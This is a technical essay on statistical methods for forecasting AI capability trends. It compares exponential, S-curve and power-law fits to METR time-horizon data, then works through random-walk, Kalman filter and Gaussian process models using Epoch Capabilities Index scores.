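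A single straight line was the best model for WeirdML, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch suggests that the benchmark's rules may explain this. A system gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent training has not concentrated on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning systems appeared, which is too little to estimate the earlier slope well. The speed-up on the other measures may not extend to every kind of task, but the analysis could also have missed a modest acceleration on WeirdML.

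### Four trajectories through METR's data

Epoch's method compares curves by their errors. A Bayesian model can also show how much the data have changed the assumptions about each curve. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) combines METR's two stages into one such model. A task's difficulty depends on the human working time plus a random deviation, because tasks of equal length are not equally hard. AI ability follows a chosen curve over time, and the model estimates the abilities, difficulties and curve together from individual passes and failures.

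Moss tried a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve for ability, which is on a logarithmic scale, so the straight line means exponential growth in hours. All four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out observations differed by at most about six points, and their predicted success rates were almost equally accurate. The forecasts for a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years were much further apart:

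| Trajectory | One month: average forecast (95% interval) | 125 years: average forecast (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031–Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028–Mar 2032) |

The S-curve almost never reaches either horizon because it levels off first. For the 125-year horizon, replacing the straight line with a quadratic makes the average forecast 31 months earlier, a shift larger than the 28-month width of the straight line's 95% interval.

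Forecasters can include that uncertainty by averaging the forecasts from several curves, giving more weight to those that seem more likely. But when the curves fit equally well, the scores hardly change the weights, and the average depends mostly on the forecaster's prior beliefs. Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite on some date. The posterior for that date was essentially the same as the prior. The model still produced a date with an interval around it, and only comparing the posterior with the prior showed that the date had not come from the data.

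Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to 2019 and that he would expect a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older systems, the four fits remained close, within about three points, but the extra data revealed a kink that no single smooth curve fit well.

Moss also treated the human working times as exact, although METR had estimated many of them without timing anyone. A later refit of the same data added the measurement error in those times and allowed the trend to bend once. It put the bend in early 2024, with the slope rising from 0.41 to 3.14 on the model's scale. When the refit weighted the broken and straight lines to give the best combined predictions, the broken line received 64% of the weight, but it predicted only slightly better than the straight line despite the large change in slope.

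In the refit, a heavy-tailed curve fitted the timing errors much better than the usual bell-shaped curve for log times. The heavy tail allows for the occasional person who takes far longer than expected. Assuming larger errors for tasks that nobody had timed made little difference.

### Has the S-curve already bent?

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They called continued exponential growth plausible and did not claim that a plateau was certain.

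Ge and colleagues start from the fact, which METR also accepts, that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-curve, since small changes in early data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. Ge and colleagues say METR's own S-curve put the inflection far in the future. Kwa and colleagues made a weaker claim, that without any sign of levelling off nobody can predict when, or whether, a plateau will come.

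Ge and colleagues then fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, which had already passed. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. These correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

That comparison strongly favours the S-curve because it measures errors in minutes. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting half the measured value counts the same for every system. In minutes, a curve that predicts half of GPT-4's measured horizon of 5.4 minutes adds about 7 to the squared error, while one that is 20% too low for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose measured horizon is 173 minutes, adds about 1,200. The last few systems therefore determine most of the fit, and their measurements are very uncertain. METR's interval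 for GPT-5, for example, ran from 68 to 281 minutes on the tasks used at the time. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the curves minimise different errors, that theirs has more parameters, and that they tested it on the same data they used to fit it.

Ge and colleagues suggest why growth might have looked exponential. They model a system's horizon as its base ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. As base ability levels off, the boost from reasoning keeps the horizon rising. Their fit puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. In their model, the horizon then plateaus unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives.

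They also prove that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each part passes its inflection point, and finally levels off. But the plateau follows from assuming that the list of parts is finite and already complete. The product's percentage growth rate also can never rise, because the percentage growth rate of every S-curve falls over time, yet METR's estimated doubling times have become shorter. The fitted version can speed up only because the reasoning boost switches on when reasoning systems appear.

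Later time horizons are strong evidence against the single S-curve. Capability at the inflection is half the ceiling, and the systems released closest to the inflection on 6 June 2025, o3 and xAI's Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the implied ceiling is about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 systems, had already reached 289 minutes on the same task set, though its interval started at 110. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached almost 12 hours in February 2026. METR had changed its tasks by then, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about five hours, roughly the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. METR's lower estimate for Opus 4.6, which excludes the public tasks, is still above this adjusted ceiling.

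In May METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the model as reaching roughly 16 hours, the upper limit of what the tasks can measure reliably. An S-curve refitted to all these systems would have a later inflection and a higher ceiling. The new scores therefore contradict the 2025 date but not the idea that growth will eventually slow.

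The two-part version is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and only then falls below it. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) noted that Opus 4.6 was already above METR's earlier trend line. Both forecasts were therefore probably too low by February, though Lee cautioned that the measurement was too noisy to show whether progress had really accelerated.

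The evidence from after July is METR's update of 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Systems did worse on work that requires judgement, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations they designed useful. Continued exponential growth on some tasks is evidence against a plateau in 2026, but five months is a short test because an S-curve is steepest at its inflection and flattens only gradually afterwards, and METR's measurements have often been uncertain by a factor of two.

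Work inside AI companies may follow a different trend. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. A straight line with a lower slope could fit that result as well as an S-curve, and four months of data from one company is too little to tell which is right.

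## Random walks and state-space models

A random walk model assumes that capability moves by a random amount at each step, starting from wherever the last step ended, so each change is permanent. In a fixed-shape trend, by contrast, a system that scores three points above the curve barely changes the prediction for the next one. The random walk requires an assumption about how fast capability can change, but no formula for the whole period.

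### A walk in continuous time

The simplest random walk has one parameter, *q*, the process variation per year. Over a period of length Δ,

**capability at the end = capability at the start + random change**

The random change has a bell-shaped distribution with mean zero and variance *q* × Δ, and changes over separate periods are independent. Since the variance grows in proportion to time, the standard deviation grows with the square root of time. With *q* = 9 points squared per year, the standard deviation is 0.9 points over a month, 3 points over a year and 6 points over four years.

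A walk with drift adds a steady gain of *μ* points a year:

**capability at the end = capability at the start + *μ* × Δ + random change**

If *q* is zero, this is the straight line again.

Irregular release dates need no special treatment in a random walk, because the variance added between two releases depends only on the time between them. With *q* = 9, the 74 days between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o add 9 × 74/365 = 1.82 to the variance. Epoch AI's September edition also includes the GPT-4 Turbo of 9 April 2024 as a record-setter in that interval. Including it splits the 74 days into 40 and 34, which add 0.99 and 0.84, the same total apart from rounding. A model that counted releases instead of days would treat the 352 days after GPT-4 and the 49 days before GPT-5.5 Pro as equal steps.

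The equation from the first section relates scores to capability: observed score = capability + measurement error. A state-space model has one equation for how a hidden quantity changes over time and another for how the observations depend on it.

### Predict and update

The Kalman filter, which R. Kalman introduced in 1960, estimates the hidden quantity one observation at a time. *Performance of the Kalman Filter and Smoother for Benchmark Studies* (2025) explains that the filter's estimates have the smallest possible average squared error if the model is right, its equations are linear and its errors are normally distributed.

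The predict step carries the last estimate forward to the next release date, adding any drift, and increases its variance by *q* × Δ. The update step combines this prediction with the new score:

**weight on the score = predicted variance ÷ (predicted variance + error variance)**

**new estimate = prediction + weight × (score − prediction)**

**new variance = (1 − weight) × predicted variance**

This is the same weighted average the forecaster used in the first section, with the prediction in place of her guess. Engineers call the weight on the new measurement the Kalman gain. *Gated KalmaNet* (2025), which adapts the filter into a memory component for neural networks, describes the gain as how far to trust that measurement over the prediction.

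Suppose there is no drift, *q* is 9, and each score's error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, or a variance of 2.25. The starting estimate is GPT-4's score, 125.8, with a variance of 2.25. The 352 days to Claude 3 Opus add 8.68 to the variance, so the predicted variance is 10.93 and the weight on the new score is 10.93 ÷ (10.93 + 2.25) = 0.83. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.9, which moves the estimate to 126.7 and reduces its variance to 1.87.

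The next 74 days add only 1.82 to the variance, bringing the predicted variance to 3.69, so the weight on GPT-4o's score is 3.69 ÷ (3.69 + 2.25) = 0.62. Claude 3 Opus's score is equally accurate but gets more weight because the prediction before it is less certain. That prediction relies on GPT-4's score, which is a weak guide to the frontier after 352 days, while the prediction for GPT-4o starts from an estimate that is only 74 days old and uses two scores. Including GPT-4 Turbo, released between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, would lower the weight on GPT-4o's score to 0.48.

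Each score can also have its own error variance. If the intervals in the first section's table are 90% intervals, half their average width implies standard errors of about 3.6 points for GPT-4, 2.2 for Claude 3 Opus and 2.1 for GPT-4o. The two weights then become 0.81 and 0.58, so the weight is still larger after the long gap than after the short one.

The table continues the calculation with errors of 1.5 points throughout. Its last column anticipates the smoothed estimates, which also use later scores.

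| System | Days since row above | Score | Weight on score | Filtered estimate | Smoothed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | 125.8 | – | 125.8 | 126.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 352 | 126.9 | 0.83 | 126.7 | 128.7 |
| GPT-4o | 74 | 128.8 | 0.62 | 128.0 | 130.7 |
| o1-preview | 122 | 135.9 | 0.66 | 133.2 | 136.4 |
| o1 | 96 | 142.7 | 0.63 | 139.2 | 141.5 |
| o3 | 120 | 147.1 | 0.66 | 144.4 | 146.4 |
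| GPT-5 | 113 | 150.0 | 0.66 | 148.1 | 150.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 103 | 153.4 | 0.64 | 151.5 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 107 | 157.9 | 0.64 | 155.6 | 157.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 49 | 161.3 | 0.54 | 158.7 | 158.7 |

The filtered estimate trails the scores. Without drift, each prediction is the previous estimate, and all nine later scores were higher than predicted. The last seven, from o1-preview on, were 2.1 to 3.8 standard deviations too high. If the model were correct, seven errors that large in a row, all in the same direction, would almost never occur.

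*Performance of the Kalman Filter and Smoother for Benchmark Studies* covers the case in target tracking where engineers test a filter designed for random paths on a single fixed path. The filter is unbiased only on average over all the paths its model could generate. The AI frontier followed just one path, and a filter with no drift term is too low along nearly all of it.

Adding a drift of 11.4 points a year, the average pace across the table, raises the final estimate from 158.7 to 160.2. It raises the forecast for 1 January 2027 more, from 158.7 to 168.1, because a walk without drift predicts no further gain. But it also introduces an error at the start of the record, where the model predicts 136.8 for Claude 3 Opus, almost ten points above the actual score. A constant drift is too fast for 2023 and somewhat slow for late 2024.

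### Filtering and smoothing

A filtered estimate uses only the scores available at the time, while a smoothed estimate also uses later ones. Forecasting requires filtered estimates, but smoothed estimates are better for reconstructing what happened in 2023, since there is no reason to ignore later scores.

A Kalman smoother runs the filter forwards, then works backwards from the last score, correcting each estimate using the next one. This raises the estimate for Claude 3 Opus from 126.7 to 128.7, which is above the system's own score. Under a driftless walk, several moderate rises are more likely than a few very large ones, so the smoother spreads part of the jump that came with o1-preview and o1 over the preceding months. If the jump was sudden, this correction makes the estimate worse.

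The gain in accuracy is easiest to see with endpoints known exactly. Let *L* be the length of a gap. Halfway across, the first endpoint gives an estimate with variance *qL*/2, and so does the second, working backwards. Averaging two independent and equally accurate estimates halves the variance, so

**variance in the middle of the gap = *qL* ÷ 4**

**variance of a forecast = *q* × time ahead**

With *q* = 9, the variance midway through the 352-day gap after GPT-4 is 2.17, a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A forecast for the same day made on GPT-4's release date, 176 days earlier, has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. For a forecast 352 days ahead, it is 2.9 points. The forecast variance keeps growing until a new score arrives, whereas the variance inside a gap never exceeds *qL*/4 when the scores at both ends are exact.

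Errors in the scores add to these figures but don't change the pattern. In the ten-score calculation, the smoothed estimate has a standard deviation of 1.4 points at GPT-4, 1.7 in the middle of the gap and 1.1 at Claude 3 Opus. The walk is therefore least certain where the scores are furthest away, whereas the straight line's standard error fell steadily over the same dates. The line's band also covers a trend with a fixed shape, while the walk's covers capability including its process variation.

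### A slope that wanders

A local linear trend model lets the drift, or slope, follow its own random walk. Capability rises at the current slope, and the slope changes by independent random amounts with variance *r* per year. Many versions also keep the random changes in capability itself, with variance *q* per year. Because the slope can change, the model can represent a lasting change of pace, such as the one after o1-preview, without anyone having to choose the date it began.

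The Kalman filter works as before but tracks two hidden quantities, the level and the slope. Over a gap of length Δ, the slope's variance grows by *r*Δ. Changes in the slope also add *r*Δ³/3 to the level's variance, because an early change keeps affecting the level for the rest of the gap. If *r* and *q* are both 9 in their respective units, one year of changes in the slope adds 3 to the level's variance and one year of direct movement adds 9. Over three years, the figures are 81 and 27. A changing slope therefore matters little for next month's forecast but dominates the forecast for 2029. Any uncertainty about today's slope adds further variance.

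When *q* is zero, capability itself is smooth and only its slope takes random steps. This is an integrated random walk. Its smoothed estimate is exactly the curve that another common method, the cubic smoothing spline, produces by minimizing

**sum of squared gaps from the scores + *λ* × total squared curvature**

where the total is the integral of the squared second derivative, *f*″(*t*)², over time. The first part rewards a curve for passing near the scores and the second penalizes bending.

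The equivalence follows from the formula for the Gaussian density. A score error *e* with variance *R* adds *e*²/(2*R*) to the negative log probability. Over a short time *dt*, the slope changes by *f*″*dt*, with variance *r* *dt*, which adds (*f*″)²*dt*/(2*r*). The starting level and slope have flat priors, so they add no penalty. The most probable curve minimizes the total, and multiplying that total by 2*R* gives the spline's formula with *λ* = *R*/*r*. Because the model is Gaussian, the most probable curve is also the posterior mean.

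The penalty is thus a prior on how quickly the pace can change. A very large *λ* gives a straight line, and a *λ* near zero gives a curve through every score. Between scores the spline is a cubic, and after the last score it continues straight at its final slope. The ordinary driftless walk corresponds to a penalty on the squared slope instead, with *λ* = *R*/*q*. Its estimate is a straight line between consecutive scores and flat after the last one. Both walks are also Gaussian processes.

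### What ten scores can tell about *q*

All these results depend on *q* and the size of the measurement error. The ten scores provide nine steps to estimate both, and either one can make the steps uneven. Their effects differ in two ways. Process variation makes changes more variable over long gaps than over short ones, while measurement error affects every step equally. Measurement error also pushes neighbouring steps in opposite directions, since a score that is too high makes the step up to it too large and the next step too small. The table has only one long gap and eight pairs of neighbouring steps in which to look for these differences.

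Even if the scores had no error, *q* would be hard to estimate. For a walk with drift, the most likely value is 25, with a 95% interval from about 13 to 102. Nearly half of the evidence for that high value comes from one step, the 1.1-point rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, where the drift predicts 11 points. Without GPT-4, the estimate drops to about 9.5. Even with twenty scores, the top of the interval would be nearly four times the bottom.

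Allowing for measurement error makes the answer vaguer. Three combinations fit the ten scores about equally well:

| Standard deviation of measurement error | Best-fitting *q* | Fit relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1 |
| 1.5 points | 18 | 0.29 |
| 1.9 points | 15 | 0.17 |

The last column compares how probable the observed scores are under each combination. None of the differences is large enough to rule out a row at the 95% level. The best-fitting combination cannot be right, because it assumes the scores contain no error and Epoch's own intervals show that they do. The scores are about 26 times less probable under a straight trend with no process variation than under the first row, which is some evidence that capability moved around its trend or that the trend was not straight.

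The estimates then depend heavily on the priors. A convenient way to choose one comes from epidemiology. *Gaussian process priors with Markov properties for effective reproduction number inference* (2025) models the number of people each infected person goes on to infect as a random walk. It divides one total variance equally among the steps, so the prior can express how far the quantity might move over the whole period. A forecaster who expects the AI frontier to stray about 5 points from its drift over the table's 37 months would divide a variance of 25 by 3.1 years and set *q* at about 8.

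The prior's shape matters as well as its centre. *Flexible Bayesian Models for Time-Varying Income Distributions* (2026) uses half-Cauchy priors for the scales that control the step sizes of its random walks. A half-Cauchy with scale 1 puts half its probability below 1 but has a long tail, so it favours smooth curves without excluding large steps.

With an error of 1.5 points, the ten scores favour *q* = 18 over *q* = 9 by about 3 to 1. A half-Cauchy prior with scale 1 on the square root of *q* favours 9 by about 2 to 1, which is not enough to overturn the scores. A half-normal prior with scale 1.5 favours 9 by about 7 to 1, which is enough. Two people with the same data could therefore disagree about how much the frontier wanders because they assumed priors with different tails.

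Their forecasts would differ too. With *q* = 9, measurement errors of 1.5 points and an uncertain drift, the 95% interval for 1 January 2027 runs from about 162 to 174. With *q* = 25 and no measurement error, it runs from 160 to 178.

### Forecast tests on 53 technologies

Forecasters can supplement a short record with data from other records. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested a random walk with drift on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. They excluded another 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The model uses the logarithm of cost, so steady drift means a constant percentage fall each year.

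Farmer and Lafond repeatedly placed themselves at a past date, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. If the yearly changes are independent, the expected squared error of a forecast *τ* years ahead, from *m* yearly changes, is proportional to

***τ* + *τ*² ÷ *m***

The first term comes from future random changes. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which accumulates with each year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast period is as long as the record.

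The drift is hard to estimate precisely because, in an exact random walk, the estimate depends only on the first and last values. The values in between cancel. For the ten AI scores, the estimate is 11.4 points a year whatever the eight systems in the middle scored. With *q* = 9 and errors of 1.5 points, the standard error of the drift is about 1.8 points a year, compared with 1.2 for the straight line's slope. Only a longer record would reduce the standard error much, and ten more releases in the same three years would hardly help.

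Observed forecast errors grew with *τ* much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as they would be if yearly changes were independent. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's change depend partly on the previous year's surprise, through a parameter *θ*. A value of 0.63 matched the errors, and tests strongly rejected *θ* = 0. With this correction, the spread of the errors also matched the predicted distribution. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead showed some sign of overestimating progress.

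Farmer and Lafond could not reliably estimate *θ* for each technology because many of the records had only 15 or 20 values. Eight of the 53 estimates hit the limits of plus or minus 1. A weighted average of the more plausible estimates was 0.25, far below the 0.63 needed to match the forecast errors. The series of ten AI scores is shorter than most of their records.

The positive *θ* means that good years tended to follow good years in these technologies. Independent measurement error would make *θ* negative, because it pushes neighbouring steps in opposite directions. Farmer and Lafond note that averaging costs over each year can produce a positive *θ* by itself. A slope that wanders slowly would too. If AI progress has similar momentum, a random walk with independent steps gives forecast intervals that are too narrow.

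Faster-improving technologies were also less predictable. The standard deviation of their yearly changes rose by about 0.76 for each unit of yearly improvement. If the AI frontier followed that ratio, its drift of 11.4 points a year would come with a standard deviation of about 8.7 points, or a *q* of 75. That is three times the most likely value from the ten scores, though still inside the 95% interval. The comparison is loose because ECI points are not logarithms of cost, but it gives a forecaster who wants a prior from outside AI a reason to choose a *q* higher than 9.

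Random walks forecast these costs better on average than straight lines fitted to the logarithm of cost, especially over short periods. This is probably because a random walk projects from the latest value, whereas a fitted line may already be above or below it. The error estimates include the occasional breaks in trend in the historical record.

### Chess ratings and the frontier

Chess ratings pose a similar problem, with games instead of benchmarks. *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments* (Glickman, 1999) uses a state-space model to describe players' changing abilities and presents a shortcut that can rate tens of thousands of players with little computation. Glickman's Glicko system gives each player a rating and a rating deviation, which measures the rating's uncertainty.

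Playing games reduces a player's deviation, and time away increases it. The help page *Ratings on Chess.com* attributes the increase to the site having no information on whether an absent player has been practising elsewhere or has not played at all. The square of the deviation grows in proportion to the time away, as *q* × Δ does in the Kalman filter. If a player's deviation is 50 points and its square grows by 1,200 a month (invented figures), a year's absence raises the deviation to 130. The player's next few results then move the rating much more than usual.

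Glicko is a filter, since it updates ratings from each new set of results without revising earlier ones. Coulom's Whole-History Rating is closer to a smoother. It re-estimates every player's entire history after each new game, so a win over an opponent who later proves strong can raise an old rating. In Coulom's experiments, it predicted results better than Glicko and the older Elo system. Revising old ratings can therefore improve forecasts, because a player's current rating depends on how strong past opponents were. Epoch's joint estimation of systems and benchmarks also revises earlier estimates as new results arrive.

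A constant *q* handles sudden jumps poorly. Glickman's later *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances* lets the process variation change over time, and gives the example of human cognitive development, which can change abruptly. The AI frontier may be another example, since it rose 13.9 points in the seven months between GPT-4o and o1. But with ten scores, even a constant *q* is very uncertain, so estimates of a changing *q* would depend almost entirely on the prior.

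Unlike a chess player, whose ability changes, a released AI model has fixed weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compares human and automated judgements of AI systems in several languages, concludes that the order of comparisons does not matter unless someone trains the model further. It therefore replaces Elo's running updates with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system one constant strength. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two systems' answers, also moved from Elo to a form of Bradley–Terry because it was more stable.

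Rating deviations are still useful for such rankings. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) points out that new systems arrive constantly and that some have been compared far more often than others, so equal ratings can differ greatly in reliability. But a system's deviation should not grow merely because nobody has tested it lately, since a model such as GPT-4 is as capable after a year without tests as it was before.

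A random walk is best used to model the frontier, which moves as developers release new systems, but the fit is imperfect. The best available score cannot fall unless a developer withdraws a system, but a random walk can. With a drift of 11.4 and *q* = 9, the model gives an 8% chance that capability falls during the 49 days between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. Such a fall makes more sense for the underlying trend than for the best available score.

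### Models of AI benchmarks

No random-walk model of AI benchmark scores seems to have been published. Ho and colleagues instead fit a straight line to the record-setting models and call the resulting forecast naive. The line rises by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. In a test using data up to September 2024, the same approach slightly underestimated later progress, as one would expect because reasoning systems arrived soon after that date.

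Item-response models, which estimate the abilities of systems and the difficulties of questions together, come closest to state-space models. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fits one to METR's results but requires the trend to follow one of a set of chosen curves. A statistician who does some work with METR reported, in a comment on the post, building a similar Bayesian model that departs somewhat further from METR's method.

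*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses a prior that each release probably improves on its predecessor, which resembles drift within a product line, but it still forecasts the frontier with straight lines. On the abstract-puzzle axis, those lines pass the strongest human groups in 2027 and 2028. Four of the model's ten runs settled on a different placement of the human groups, which shifts such dates by a few months to years.

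Replacing the chosen curve in Moss's model with a random walk with drift would make the model dynamic. The walk's variance between two releases would equal *q* times the number of days between them. The individual passes and failures would help to estimate the measurement error, which the ten summary scores cannot do. But they would not add releases, and the number of releases limits how well anyone can estimate *q*.

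## Gaussian processes and local averages

A Gaussian process specifies directly how strongly capability on any two dates is correlated. The random walk, which connects two dates only through the steps between them, is a special case. Gaussian processes are attractive for AI trends because the fitted trend can change slope gradually, without the analyst having to specify when. Epoch AI has acknowledged that real accelerations may be more continuous than the single breakpoint used in its own test.

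Searches of preprints and the web found no Gaussian process fitted to the ECI, METR's time horizons or any other series of AI benchmark scores over time. Epoch AI and Ho and colleagues use straight lines. Nguyen and Fithian fit a flexible curve, but over task length instead of time. The calculations in this section are therefore demonstrations on the ten July ECI scores.

### Mean functions and kernels

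Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, is the standard textbook. It defines a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Here the variables are capability on each date, and two functions fix the whole distribution:

- The mean function, *m*(*t*), is the prior's best guess of capability on date *t*.
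- The kernel, *k*(*t*, *t*′), is the covariance between capability on dates *t* and *t*′. When the two dates are the same, it gives the prior variance, *σ*².

A set of university notes, *Gaussian processes*, plots curves drawn from such a prior. Each curve consists of correlated random values at 100 points along the axis, joined by straight lines. Other kernels would make the curves rougher, straighter or periodic.

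Many kernels are stationary, meaning they depend only on the separation *r* between two dates. Formulas for four common ones appear below, where *ℓ* is the length scale. Multiplying each formula by *σ*² gives the kernel.

| Kernel | Correlation at separation *r* | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−*r*/*ℓ*) | Unbroken but jagged, with no definite slope |
| Matérn 3/2 | (1 + √3*r*/*ℓ*) × e^(−√3*r*/*ℓ*) | A definite slope that changes jaggedly |
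| Matérn 5/2 | (1 + √5*r*/*ℓ* + 5*r*²/3*ℓ*²) × e^(−√5*r*/*ℓ*) | A definite slope and a definite curvature |
| Squared-exponential | e^(−*r*²/2*ℓ*²) | Smooth to every order |

The same length scale implies different correlations in different kernels. At a separation of one length scale, the correlation is 37% for the exponential kernel, 48% for Matérn 3/2 and 61% for the squared-exponential.

The exponential kernel can't be used to estimate the rate of progress on a particular date, because its curves have no defined slope. The squared-exponential kernel produces extremely smooth curves. Rasmussen and Williams cite the statistician Michael Stein, who considers such strong smoothness unrealistic for many physical processes and recommends the Matérn family instead. They add that the smoother members of that family are hard to distinguish from the squared-exponential using finite, noisy data.

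The linear kernel, *σ*₀² + *σ*₁²*tt*′, is not stationary. Every curve it produces is a straight line with a random height at *t* = 0 and a random slope. If both variances are very large, the posterior mean is the least-squares line. Kernels can also be added, so a linear kernel plus an exponential one describes a straight trend of unknown slope with process variation around it.

A random walk that starts from a known value at *t* = 0 has the kernel

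***k*(*t*, *t*′) = *q* × the earlier of *t* and *t*′**

This is because capability on the later date equals capability on the earlier date plus an independent change. The two dates share only the movement up to the earlier one, which has variance *q* times the time elapsed by then. This kernel isn't stationary either. Two dates 100 days apart have a larger covariance late in the walk than early on, because they share more movement.

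### The posterior

Suppose there are *n* scores and the modeller wants capability on some date *t*. The textbook's chapter *Regression* derives the two central formulas. With a mean function and separate errors included, they are

**estimate = *m*(*t*) + kᵀ(K + N)⁻¹(y − m)**

**variance = *σ*² − kᵀ(K + N)⁻¹k**

The terms are as follows:

- y − m is the list of deviations, each score minus the mean function on its release date.
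- k is the list of covariances between capability on date *t* and capability on each release date. Scores from nearby dates have large entries.
- K is the *n*-by-*n* table of covariances between the release dates themselves.
- N is a table of the same size for measurement error.
- The inverse, (K + N)⁻¹, discounts scores that are noisy and scores that largely repeat one another because their dates are close.

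The estimate is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the scores' deviations from their own prior means. Its variance is the prior variance minus the reduction from observing the scores.

The chapter assumes equal errors, so its N has the same number in every diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. When errors are unequal, each diagonal entry is that system's squared standard error. Epoch's July intervals imply entries of about 13 for GPT-4, 5 for Claude 3 Opus and 4 for GPT-4o. Errors that two systems share go in the off-diagonal entry for that pair.

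Epoch's September edition lists no interval for GPT-5 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two systems that fix the scale. Setting their errors to zero forces the fitted curve exactly through their scores of 150 and 130. That makes sense only if the other entries describe errors relative to those two systems, and it doesn't mean that anyone has measured GPT-5 perfectly.

The variance formula for a Gaussian process uses the dates, the errors and the kernel, but not the scores. Once the kernel is fixed, the band is therefore equally wide whether the next score falls on the curve or ten points above it. A surprising score can widen the band only if it leads the modeller to change the kernel.

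### The middle of the 352-day gap

The date halfway between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 6 September 2023, is 176 days from each. Take a length scale of half a year, 182.5 days, and treat both scores as exact. Let *a* be the correlation between the midpoint and either endpoint, and *b* the correlation between the two endpoints. By symmetry the two deviations get the same weight, *w*, and the formula for the estimate reduces to *w* + *bw* = *a*. So

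**share of the endpoints' average deviation kept = 2*a* ÷ (1 + *b*)**

**share of the prior variance left = 1 − 2*a*² ÷ (1 + *b*)**

For the exponential kernel, *a* = e^(−0.964) = 0.381 and *b* = e^(−1.929) = 0.145. The share kept is 0.762 ÷ 1.145, or 67%, and the variance left is 75%. For the squared-exponential kernel, *a* = 0.628 and *b* = 0.156, so the share kept is 109% and the variance left is 32%.

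| Kernel | Midpoint to endpoint, *a* | Endpoint to endpoint, *b* | Deviation kept | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.38 | 0.15 | 67% | 75% |
| Matérn 3/2 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 87% | 56% |
| Matérn 5/2 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 94% | 49% |
| Squared-exponential | 0.63 | 0.16 | 109% | 32% |

At this length scale, the four kernels give the same correlation between the endpoints. Nearly all the difference in the results comes from how they treat the midpoint.

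The midpoint estimate can keep 109% of a deviation because the curve is assumed to be smooth. Suppose both systems scored 10 points above the mean function. With the squared-exponential kernel and GPT-4's score alone, the estimate is 6.3 points above the mean at the midpoint and only 1.6 points above it by the time of Claude 3 Opus. The second score is then 8.4 points higher than predicted. A smooth curve can't rise that much suddenly, so it must already have been higher at the midpoint. This raises the midpoint estimate by 4.6 points, to 10.9 points above the mean.

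The exponential kernel starts from 3.8 points at the midpoint. Its jagged curves can recover late, so the second score adds only 2.8 points. This kernel never keeps the full deviation across a gap, because its *b* equals *a*², and 2*a* is less than 1 + *a*² when *a* is below 1. The squared-exponential kernel keeps more than 100% of the deviation across gaps shorter than about 2.2 length scales (403 days here) and less than 100% across longer ones. The random walk keeps exactly 100% because its estimate is the plain average of the endpoints.

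Measurement error reduces both weights, especially GPT-4's. With a prior standard deviation of 5 points and Epoch's error sizes, the exponential kernel's weights fall from 0.33 each to 0.22 for GPT-4 and 0.29 for Claude 3 Opus. The share of prior variance that remains rises from 75% to 80%.

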